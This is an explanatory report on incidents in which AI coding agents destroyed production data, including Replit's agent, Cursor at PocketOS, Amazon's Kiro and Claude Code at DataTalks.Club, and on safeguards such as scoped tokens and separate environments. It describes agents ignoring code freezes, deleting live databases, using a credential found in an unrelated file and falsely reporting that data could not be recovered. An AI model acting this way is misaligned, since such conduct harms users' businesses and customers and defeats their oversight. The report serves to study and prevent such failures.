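The puzzle is only a mild deterrent. In the documentation's example, solving it takes 16 million calculations in sequence, so extra processors can't speed up one puzzle, but they can solve many at once. If each puzzle took 20 seconds, one processor core could solve about 4,300 a day. The limit on account creation therefore matters more, and Cloudflare doesn't publish it.

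Employers have a different problem, because an unclaimed temporary account has no connection to the company whose agent created it, and the company's Cloudflare logs don't record it. An agent could upload customer records to a public page, and an hour later the account would be gone. Agents may well find the feature without being told, because Wrangler suggests it. *Cloudflare Temporary Deploy Skill* also gives Nous Research's Hermes agent instructions for using it.

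Ronald Simons, a company founder quoted by InfoQ, asks how anyone will establish lasting ownership and accountability for what agents build. Claiming a temporary account gives it an owner, but Cloudflare's documentation describes no way for an employer to list the temporary accounts its agents have created. A company can track these accounts itself by keeping its agents' transcripts and recording their network traffic. It can also block the address that Wrangler uses to request temporary accounts.

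### When a claimed experiment becomes permanent

Claiming an account removes its deadline and keeps everything the agent put there, including databases. In Willison's test, the claim page showed a countdown, the name of the Worker and a button. A person with ten minutes left can't review much code, and the countdown encourages them to claim the account first and review the code later, which many will forget to do.

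Anyone who has the claim link can take ownership of the account, so an agent that posts it in a shared chat or a public code repository could give the account away. Cloudflare tells platforms to show the link only to the intended user and keep it out of logs, but when an agent runs Wrangler, the link appears in Wrangler's ordinary output, which many companies record.

Cloudflare recommends permanent accounts for production. As with an AWS sandbox, reviewing the code and redeploying it to an account the company already controls is safer than claiming the temporary account. Claiming makes sense mainly when the account contains data that the agent can't easily recreate.

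### Imitating the cloud on a laptop

An agent can also experiment without a real cloud account. LocalStack sells a program that imitates many AWS services on the user's computer. The agent creates storage buckets and databases as usual, but they exist only on that machine, and AWS doesn't charge for them. Each run can have its own copy of the program, so agents don't interfere with one another.

In the company's demonstration, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built a system that counts the words in uploaded files and sends the result to a queue. No result arrived the first time, because the agent hadn't given its program permission to write to the queue. The agent used LocalStack's records to identify the missing permission, added it and got the system working.

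The demonstration depended on `LOCALSTACK_ENFORCE_IAM`, a setting that is off by default. Without it, LocalStack notes permission errors but lets the requests through, so the faulty version would have seemed to work and then failed on AWS. Anyone testing an agent's permissions locally should turn the setting on.

A local imitation also can't show what AWS would charge or how a system performs under heavy traffic. It isolates only the requests that the agent sends to it. If the laptop has real AWS credentials, a command with the wrong address or profile goes to the real cloud, so the agent should run where those credentials aren't available.

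## The Replit deletion and the separation of test from live data

Replit is a service where people build software by describing it to an AI agent and publish it from the same page. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app on Replit when the agent deleted its live database. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, but that instruction was the only protection because the app did not separate experiments from live data.

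### The trial and the deletion

Lemkin was building a web app around a database of business contacts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts in order. On 12 July he said he had made a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of his $25 subscription, and said he didn't mind.

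The agent had also been inventing data and reports, and misreporting a test. Lemkin wrote on 18 July that it was "constantly ignoring code freezes" (periods in which nobody may change a program). Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces the post, which places the deletion at the end of the previous day's work.

The agent first told Lemkin that the database "appears empty", according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. When Lemkin questioned it, it replied that it had run database commands without permission. It also told him that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state because it had destroyed every version. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The next day he posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze on Replit, and the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

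Lemkin says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr's own account links these warnings to the freeze, while The Register seems to link them to the fake data.

### What Lemkin, the agent and Replit each said

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He wrote that a "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. His post confirms the deletion, but several other details come only from Lemkin or the agent's output.

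| Claim | Lemkin | The agent | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Reported it | Admitted it | Confirmed it |
| Testing and live use shared one database | Reported it | – | Confirmed it |
| The data covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | Reported it | Gave these figures | Gave no figures |
| A freeze was in force | Reported it | Agreed | Acknowledged complaints about freezes |
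| The agent "panicked" at empty query results | Repeated it | Gave this as its reason | Didn't address it |
| Nobody could recover the data | Found this false | Claimed it | Said it had backups |

The agent's explanation deserves little weight because a language model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible reason whether or not it describes what happened. Two of this agent's other statements were wrong. It said it had destroyed "months of work", though the trial had lasted nine days, and that recovery was impossible. When Lemkin asked it to score the damage out of 100, it answered 95, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, but that score is not a measurement of the damage.

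Masad said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation, LatestLY reports, which is a simpler explanation than deceit for its false claim about recovery. Lemkin could have checked the claim, because Replit's public quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes, according to The Stack. The rollback worked because the database's host, Neon, kept a history that Replit could use to restore the database to an earlier state. Deleting the current records doesn't erase that history.

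Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit doesn't appear to have published the postmortem, so the exact command and the reason for it remain unknown.

### One database for testing and live use

A program usually connects to its database through a connection string, a line of text that contains the database's address and password. Replit stores this string in a setting called `DATABASE_URL`. When Lemkin's app was built, the workspace where the agent experimented and the published app both connected to the same database, so a command to delete test records would have deleted the live ones too.

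Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that sharing a database made changes simple, since nobody had to carry a new column or table from one database to another. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a hobby project with no users.

Lemkin didn't know the databases weren't separate. SaaStr writes that the team never imagined that the preview and development databases would be "the same single database". Other customers had noticed. In the Replit forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a new user worries that the next update will overwrite live data, and another user replies that Replit doesn't directly support separate databases.

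### Why the freeze did not hold

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a conversation. It could work only if the instruction was still in the model's context and the model recognized that it applied to the next command and followed it. The database did not enforce the freeze, so it ran the command because the password and the command were both valid.

An enforced limit takes effect when the system receives the command. Suppose Lemkin had given the agent a database login that could read records but not write them. The agent could still have ignored the freeze and sent the command, but the database would have returned an error.

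Enforcing the code freeze by locking the app's code files wouldn't have protected the data, because a database command can delete data without changing those files. Taking away the agent's permission to delete rows isn't quite enough either. Replit uses PostgreSQL, a common database system in which the owner of a table can always delete the whole table and can restore its own permissions. The agent's login must therefore not own anything in the live database.

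### What Replit changed

Within days, Masad announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, documentation for the agent, and a planning-only mode. Replit introduced these changes over the following year.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Separate databases in beta |
| August 2025 | The agent can consult Replit's documentation; a new database screen makes it easier to tell development from production |
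| September 2025 | Plan mode |
| December 2025 | A new database system becomes the default for new apps |
| June 2026 | Replit shuts down older databases that several apps shared |

According to Replit, an app on the new system automatically gets a production database when its owner first publishes it, if the development database contains data. On the older system, the owner had to turn this on in the publishing settings. Copying an app on the older system also copied its connection string, so both apps and their published versions used one database. An agent working on the copy could have damaged the original's live data. Replit removed this risk almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his live data.

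Separation also meant that changes to the database's structure had to be carried over to live data. In *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, a user with decades of database experience wants to turn a text field into a fixed list of choices but sees no way to do it without risking the existing records. Thom describes how Replit addressed this by having a deterministic tool called drizzle-kit work out the changes. This is a sensible choice for the one step that has to write to the live database, because the same input always gives the same result.

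### How the separation works now

The agent's sessions and the published app still both use a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, but it now has a different value in each place:

1. In the workspace, it points to the development database, which the agent can change freely.
2. In the published app, it points to the production database, which the agent can't modify.
3. If the agent needs to look at live data, it reads a copy that accepts no changes.
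4. When the owner publishes an update, drizzle-kit prepares the changes in structure. Replit flags any that could remove data and lets the owner test the app on a temporary copy of production.
5. Replit applies the changes only after the owner approves them.

If the agent ran the July command today, it would empty the development database. The owner could restore it from a checkpoint, and the published app's customers wouldn't notice. The publishing step also works as a partial code freeze, because even if the agent ignores an instruction to leave the code alone, its edits don't reach the live app until somebody publishes them.

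An agent's changes can still affect live data in several ways. For example, the agent might rename a column from "phone" to "mobile" in development. At publishing, Replit treats this as a deletion and drops the phone numbers unless the owner confirms that it is a rename. Many of Replit's customers can't read a database change and may approve it anyway.

The agent also writes the code that the published app runs, and that code has full access to the production database. If the agent writes a nightly cleanup that selects the wrong records, the app will delete them. Testing on the temporary copy could catch this, but only if the cleanup runs during the test.

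Replit's protection covers only the database Replit manages. If an app uses another company's database and the password is in the workspace, the agent can presumably write to it. Replit also warns owners not to paste the production connection string into a chat, because it contains the password.

Real data is least protected before the app is first published, when there is no production database. Somebody building a contacts app may load real contacts on the first day to see how it looks, and the agent can delete all of them. The owner should keep real data out of the app until it has a production database, or keep the original file elsewhere.

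None of this keeps live data private from the agent. It can read the read-only copy, and since February 2026 it has also been able to read the published app's logs, according to Replit (2026). Reading the logs helps it fix errors, but logs often contain customers' details.

### Which change would have prevented the deletion

| Change | Effect on the July deletion |
|---|---|
| Separate databases, with no write access to the live one | Prevents it |
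| Planning-only mode | Makes it less likely |
| Documentation for the agent | None, though the false claim about recovery becomes less likely |
| Better rollback | None, though recovery becomes easier |

Both parts of the first row are necessary, because the agent could still have connected to the wrong database if it had the passwords to both.

Replit's *Plan Mode* describes a setting in which the agent could discuss the project without changing code or data. The setting would have helped only if Lemkin had chosen it, and for most of those nine days he wanted the agent to keep building. SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze, and *Plan Mode* doesn't explain how it prevented changes. Replit might have removed the agent's tools for editing files and running commands, or only added a line to its instructions, which would be a weaker safeguard. In *New agent Build & Plan modes*, Steve asked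 the agent about the mode, and it answered that the mode was no guarantee. That is weak evidence, because Lemkin's agent described its own abilities poorly.

Replit has since come to rely more on instructions. According to its current documentation, users can plan "without a separate mode" by asking for a plan in ordinary words and telling the agent to wait before building. This is convenient, but Lemkin declared his freeze the same way. The change is tolerable because even if the agent fails to wait, it can no longer write to the production database.

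### Whether better models make enforcement unnecessary

Models have improved a great deal since July 2025, and one could reply that a current one would simply have obeyed. It very likely would have, on any given day. Whether that is good enough depends on how many days there are:

chance of at least one deletion = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an agent with write access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying live data against instructions in any one session. A company that runs 50 sessions a day on 250 working days, or 12,500 a year, would have a 71% chance of losing live data at least once that year. To bring this down to 1%, the chance per session would have to be about 1 in 1.2 million.

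Showing that a model is this reliable would be hard. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure, or about 3.7 million sessions here. Those sessions would have to resemble the ones in which things go wrong. SaaStr's, for example, came after more than 100 hours of work and, if the agent's account is right, some unexpected empty results. The tester would also have to start again whenever the vendor changed the model.

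Such a test would have to measure whether the agent still has the freeze instruction, as well as whether it obeys it. Agents compress the record of a long session to save space, and the compressed record might omit the instruction, leaving the model unable to follow it. There is no evidence that this happened in Lemkin's case.

A model that follows instructions perfectly can also act on a false assumption. Lemkin believed his test and live data were separate. If he had asked such a model to reset the test data, and it had worked from the same assumption, it would have followed the instruction exactly and deleted the live records.

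Enforcing the separation between test and live data on Replit takes little money or effort. Replit stops charging for a production database's computing after five idle minutes, so the owner of a quiet app pays mainly for storage. The owner also has to review changes when publishing, which is a nuisance but takes only minutes. Giving up the separation would make sense only if the model were extraordinarily reliable.

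Better models are still useful because separating test from live data doesn't prevent every harmful change. The database will run a faulty cleanup from the published app just as it runs a correct one, so the owner depends on the agent having written the right code.

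## PocketOS, Amazon's Kiro and agents holding production credentials

Separating test data from live data protects the live data only while the agent has no credential for it. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, kept a separate staging environment (a test copy of the live system). In April 2026 an AI agent working in staging found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted an environment that AWS customers relied on. Kiro was working with an engineer's permissions, so it didn't need to find a key.

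### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk on which a database keeps its files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
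3. It went looking for a credential and found a Railway token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`. The volume held the production database, which disappeared within nine seconds along with the volume's backups.

This happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

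PocketOS got all its data back, according to Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Railway keeps offsite copies in case of disasters, which presumably made this possible. The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and manual work.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. As with Replit's agent, this may not be the real reason. The agent also said it had broken a safety rule, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git (a tool that tracks versions of code) and doesn't mention cloud storage.

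Cursor advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy production, but they would have been hard to apply here. The agent used curl, an ordinary program for sending web requests, and the instruction to delete was one word inside the request. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the limits have to be built into the provider's tokens and the code that handles deletions. The incident supports his conclusion.

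### What the token could do

Crane and Railway agree on the host and the type of key, but disagree on whether PocketOS could have used a safer one. Crane says every Railway token has full rights and that customers can't limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access:

| Access | Reach |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the customer's account |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
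| Project token | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth, for other companies' apps | Whatever the user grants |

The token in the file was an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup page didn't make the choice of token obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

So Crane was wrong that narrower tokens didn't exist, but he seems to be right that tokens couldn't be restricted by operation. None of the three ordinary tokens in Abdelwahab's list is limited to a task such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, Crane would have needed a token with access to production, which presumably could still have deleted the volume. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but very possibly not this database.

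### What Railway changed

Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its web page, but when a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. It now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes and to the backups.

This is probably the most useful change, because it works regardless of who sends the request or why. Crane was contacting Railway within ten minutes, so he could have reversed the deletion himself that afternoon. With a less busy database, people might not notice the deletion in time. If an agent deletes it at five o'clock on the Friday before a bank holiday Monday, the deletion becomes final on Sunday, two days before anyone is back at work.

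Abdelwahab's statement that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is true of this exact request. But an agent with an account token could presumably still read the database's password from the project's settings, connect to the database and erase its tables. The volume would still exist, so there would be no volume deletion to undo.

Railway also encourages agents to connect through its Model Context Protocol server, where tokens are short-lived, the user picks which projects to share, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" with this setup. But an agent with a command line isn't confined to those tools. If an old account token is still on the disk, the agent can use it to send its own request, as the one at PocketOS did.

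### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

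According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

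The newspaper's sources linked the other outage to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon says no second event affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the incident took place elsewhere in Amazon.

### What evidence would settle the cause

Amazon's and the Financial Times's accounts of the December outage are compatible on most points. Amazon didn't dispute that Kiro made the change, and the Financial Times reported that Kiro had an engineer's permissions. The outage required both an agent that chose deletion and a role that allowed it. Amazon explained how the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose to delete a system that customers were using.

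Amazon also uses "user error" broadly, to cover any mistake a person could have caught. In March 2026, responding to another Financial Times report, about its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". It then explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

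Evidence of several kinds could decide between the accounts of the Kiro outage:

| Evidence | Would support the newspaper's sources | Would support Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the session | The engineer wanted a small fix and Kiro chose deletion | The engineer told Kiro to rebuild the environment |
| Kiro's approval settings | Kiro went ahead without asking | The engineer approved the deletion or had switched approvals off |
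| History of the role | Agents routinely got permissions this broad | Somebody had widened this one role by mistake |
| Repeated trials on a copy of the system | Kiro often deletes it and engineers rarely do | Both delete it about equally often |

Amazon has most of this evidence and, according to the newspaper, wrote an internal postmortem, but The Stack notes that AWS publishes only about one full postmortem a year. Drafts would be worth seeing too, because later versions may leave out relevant details. In the shopping-site case, Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that this reference was gone before the meeting for which the document was written.

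Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. That statement is informative only if Amazon has compared a large number of changes. Suppose engineers cause one outage in every 10,000 changes and agents cause two. Amazon would need about 235,000 changes by engineers and as many by agents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A company of its size may well have that many, but its statement gave no counts.

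### Whether the remedy depends on the cause

A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the outage under either explanation of the incident. AWS afterwards introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that AWS didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. This matters because a colleague who approves an engineer's access doesn't see what the agent later does with it.

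If agents turn out to be more likely than engineers to delete things, correcting one misconfigured role won't be enough, and an agent should have fewer permissions than the engineer who runs it. Giving the agent a narrower role takes little effort, so AWS's customers needn't wait for the evidence before doing it.

Amazon is right that tools without AI can also cause outages. Engadget mentions a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that was far more disruptive than the December one, and Amazon blamed it on a bug in its ordinary automation software. The same limits on deletion should therefore apply to scripts and deployment systems, whether or not they use an AI model.

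### Five preventive steps

| Step | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| Keep production secrets out of the agent's reach | Prevents it | No effect, since Kiro had the engineer's permissions |
| Short-lived credentials | Prevents it, unless the token was new | No effect by itself |
| Tokens limited to one environment and operation | Prevents it | Prevents it if the role can't delete |
| Human approval for deletion | Prevents it if the approver can see what the volume holds | Prevents it if the approver understands the plan |
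| A separate identity for each agent | Helps only if the agent can't use other keys | Prevents it if the identity can't delete |

An agent running under an engineer's login can usually read everything the engineer can, so moving the PocketOS token to another folder would have achieved little. It is safer to run the agent in a container that holds only the files for its task. Production keys can go in a secrets manager, which releases them only to approved programs such as the deployment system. Scanning the code for forgotten keys is worthwhile, but it misses the logins that command-line tools often save elsewhere on the disk, and a browser may still be signed in to the provider. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to count API keys, SSH keys, OAuth grants and open sessions in an agent's potential blast radius, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges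 Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC also warns that an agent might find a weakness in its sandbox and escape, so a container reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

**Short-lived credentials.** Crane's token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent found it. If an engineer changes a domain once a month and creates a one-hour token each time, a usable token exists for about one hour in 730. An agent that tries to use the token at any other time gets an error.

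Expiring credentials wouldn't have stopped Kiro, because the engineer was at work and had valid ones. An everyday role that couldn't delete anything might have stopped it. If permission to delete came only on request and lasted a few minutes, Kiro would have had to stop until somebody requested it.

**Limits on environment and operation.** PocketOS needed a token that could manage its domains in production, but not one that could delete volumes. The agent needed to make changes only in staging. If each job had its own token with only those permissions, neither token could have been used for the deletion, but Railway would have to let customers limit tokens by operation as well as by environment.

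AWS already offers both. An action has to pass every layer of policy above an account, so a service control policy on production accounts could deny deletion to every role except the deployment system's. That would have blocked deletion even by an engineer's role with overly broad permissions. There would still be a gap to close, because CloudFormation can work under its own role. An agent that can't delete a database directly may still be able to delete it by editing the template that describes it.

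Crane wants providers to protect deletion with a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name. But an agent can easily type a name, and it can also enter a code sent by email if it can read the mailbox. The approval has to come through a login or device that the agent can't use.

The approver also has to know what they are approving. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`. If the agent had asked Crane to approve deleting a staging volume with that code, he might reasonably have agreed. The provider should write the approval message itself, because the agent's description could repeat the agent's mistake. The message should give the volume's environment, its size and the time of the last change.

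By default, Kiro requests authorisation from the person running it, who may share its assumptions or may have stopped reading the prompts. If an agent asks before each of 300 commands a day and every prompt takes 20 seconds to read properly, the engineer spends 100 minutes a day reading prompts, which few people will keep up. If the agent asks only before actions that are hard to reverse, perhaps two or three prompts a day remain, and a second person can check those.

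A delay is a good alternative when nobody is available to approve, although it suits stored data better than running services. Being able to undo the deletion might have shortened the Cost Explorer outage, but customers would still have lost the service when Kiro deleted the environment.

### Separate identities and official guidance

In May 2026 six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, rather than a person's, and credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also say that agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when an action such as deleting critical records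 needs approval.

The NCSC followed with interim advice on 20 August, ahead of formal guidance. According to DIGIT, it recommends giving an agent an identity distinct from those of human users and individual systems. That rules out the arrangement the Financial Times described at AWS. A separate identity would also have helped settle the argument afterwards, since the logs would have shown which requests came from Kiro and which from the engineer.

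At PocketOS, a separate identity would have helped less. The agent could have had its own staging identity and still used Crane's token, because Railway accepts such a token from anyone who holds it. For agents' calls to services, the six agencies recommend a stronger check called mutual TLS, in which both sides prove who they are with private keys. If Railway had required this for Crane's token, and Crane had kept the private key on a device the agent couldn't use, the token in the file would not have been enough by itself.

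The same guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. PocketOS could fairly have claimed to be doing this, because the agent's task was routine and in staging, but the risk came from what the agent could reach. An organisation should therefore judge a task's risk by the credentials the agent can reach as well as by the instructions it is given.

More detailed standards are coming. NIST, the US standards agency, is publishing a series on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers the systems that manage those identities.

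NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though its ten voluntary practices may also apply to companies that use such agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The PocketOS deletion appears to fit this definition, since Crane never asked for it and no attacker was involved. Whether the Kiro outage fits depends on what the engineer asked for or approved, which only Amazon's records can show. One of the ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. At PocketOS, that would have meant revoking the token and searching for others like it before anyone restarted Cursor.

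## The DataTalks.Club deletion and shared infrastructure

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted a production database using permissions that its user, Alexey Grigorev, had deliberately given it. The agent at PocketOS, by contrast, used a key that nobody had meant it to have. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He teaches Terraform, the tool that carried out the deletion, and he saw the command and let it run.

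The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS recovered it about a day later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

### One setup for two sites

Grigorev was moving a second site, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he writes that the site consisted of static pages on GitHub Pages. He planned to copy these to AWS first and replace them later with a full web application.

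The course platform already had a private network on AWS and a bastion host, a server through which administrators reach the machines inside. Grigorev decided to use both for the new site, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the sites apart. He recalls that it suggested a new Terraform project, in a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He overruled it and added the new site to the platform's existing project, which already contained the test and live versions.

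### How Terraform keeps track of resources

Infrastructure as code means describing cloud resources in text files and letting a tool create them. In Terraform, `terraform plan` lists the changes that would make the cloud match the files, and `terraform apply` carries them out. `terraform destroy` deletes everything the project manages.

The text files describe a database but don't identify which real database in AWS they mean. Terraform records that link in a separate state file. *Purpose of Terraform State*, published by Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, explains that early prototypes used tags on the resources instead, but not all resources support tags. By default, the state file sits in the folder where the user runs Terraform. Before each operation, Terraform checks the resources in that file against the cloud, but it doesn't search the account for other resources.

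Suppose the text files describe four resources: a network, a database and a server for the course platform, and a server for the new site. The first three already exist as network-1, database-1 and server-1. The outcome of each command depends on the state file:

| State file | Resources on record | `apply` creates | `destroy` deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | None | All four | Nothing |
| The platform's real file | network-1, database-1, server-1 | The new site's server | network-1, database-1, server-1 |
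| Left by an interrupted run | network-2, server-2 | A second database and the new site's server | network-2, server-2 |

The platform's real file is correct, and anyone adding the new site needs it. But if somebody wanted to delete duplicates and thought the folder contained the file from the interrupted run, `destroy` would delete the whole platform and leave the duplicates running, because the real file doesn't list them.

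### From duplicates to deletion

Grigorev's project went through all three situations in about an hour. Around 10 pm, he started deploying the new site from a new laptop. The state file was on his old computer, not in S3 as he thought, so the plan listed about a hundred resources to create instead of the five or six he expected. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission requests, so it began creating them while he was still wondering about the number. By the time he stopped it, it had already created some duplicates.

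Grigorev asked the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to delete only the duplicates. By his account, he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the state file with the platform's real one, and he didn't notice.

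Some of the duplicates were hard to remove, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created them and could delete them more cleanly. That would have been right with the earlier state file, but with the new one the command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers, the bastion host and the cluster that ran the application. Grigorev realised this when the course website stopped loading.

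Terraform worked as designed. According to HashiCorp, `destroy` deletes every resource in the state file and nothing outside it. Grigorev's instruction to spare production had no effect on the command because the state file doesn't record which resources the owner wants to keep.

Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete, warns that "There is no undo" and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that confirmation. Reading the list first might have helped, since it would have included the production database. A prompt that showed only the command wouldn't have helped, because he saw the command and agreed with it. According to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, running `terraform plan -destroy` shows the same list without deleting anything, and `-target` limits a deletion to one resource and its dependencies.

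Press reports simplified the story. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake only created duplicates, and the deletion also required the swapped state file. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the command wiped both sites, but Grigorev describes only the course platform as destroyed. The new site's pages were apparently still on GitHub, so that site had little on AWS to lose.

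### Why the snapshots disappeared

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database at 2 am every night. The list of events showed the latest backup, but when he clicked on it, nothing opened.

RDS, AWS's managed database service, ties automatic backups to their database. When someone deletes the database, AWS deletes these backups too unless the request asks to keep them, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*. Customers have had that option since November 2018, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018). Other copies last longer:

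| Copy | When someone deletes the database |
|---|---|
| Automatic backup | AWS deletes it by default |
| Automatic backup that the request asks to keep | Stays until its retention period ends |
| Automatic backup replicated to another region | Stays, even if the request doesn't ask to keep it |
| Final snapshot, which AWS takes just before deletion | Stays until somebody deletes it |
| Snapshot that a user took by hand | Stays until somebody deletes it |

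Deleting automated backups along with the database is a suitable default for an agent's sandbox, where leftover backups only cost money. In production, one mistaken request can then delete both the data and the obvious way to recover it. Terraform has the same default, and in GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, engineers ask to turn it off so that they can restore a database if Terraform deletes it by accident.

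AWS also takes a final snapshot unless the deletion request skips it. Support staff told Grigorev that the request was clearly to delete everything, so his Terraform files presumably skipped the snapshot.

Deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete a database, would have saved the data. AWS turns it on by default for databases that people create in the web console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. The console also makes people type "delete me" before it deletes a database. In Terraform, deletion protection is off by default, according to OpenFabr's copy of the documentation. A database that an agent creates from code therefore starts with less protection than one a person creates by hand, though the agent's database probably needs more.

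### The recovery

Grigorev's support plan didn't let him report a technical problem, so he upgraded around midnight. Support replied within about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that didn't appear in his console. After a long call, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. One recovered table, which held students' answers, had 1,943,200 rows.

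Meanwhile Grigorev rebuilt the other parts of the platform with Terraform, which went fairly quickly, but Terraform couldn't recreate the students' answers.

According to AWS's documentation, recovery "might be possible for up to six days after the deletion request". AWS doesn't guarantee this, and like Railway's 48-hour delay, it helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If AWS had found nothing, Grigorev thought he could plan a recovery for the course then in progress, but the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

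The restored snapshot may also have been slightly out of date. If it was the one from 2 am, it was 21 hours old at the time of the deletion and would be missing anything students had submitted since it was taken. Grigorev doesn't mention such a gap.

### What Grigorev changed

He started on new safeguards while he was still waiting for AWS.

| Change | Effect on the February events |
|---|---|
| State file in S3 | No duplicates, so no clean-up |
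| Separate Terraform project for the new site | Makes the deletion less likely, but the agent could still unpack the wrong state file |
| `prevent_destroy` in the Terraform files | Stops the whole `destroy` |
| Deletion protection in AWS | Saves the database, but not the network or servers |
| Nightly copies outside Terraform | Makes recovery faster |
| Grigorev runs every command himself | Prevents the deletion if he reads the list |

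Storing the state file in S3 keeps it from being left behind on an old laptop. AWS's *Backend best practices* also recommends keeping old versions of the file, storing test and production state separately, and giving most users read-only access to production state. But moving the file to S3 doesn't make `destroy` any safer, because an agent that runs the command in the platform's folder will now always have the platform's real state file.

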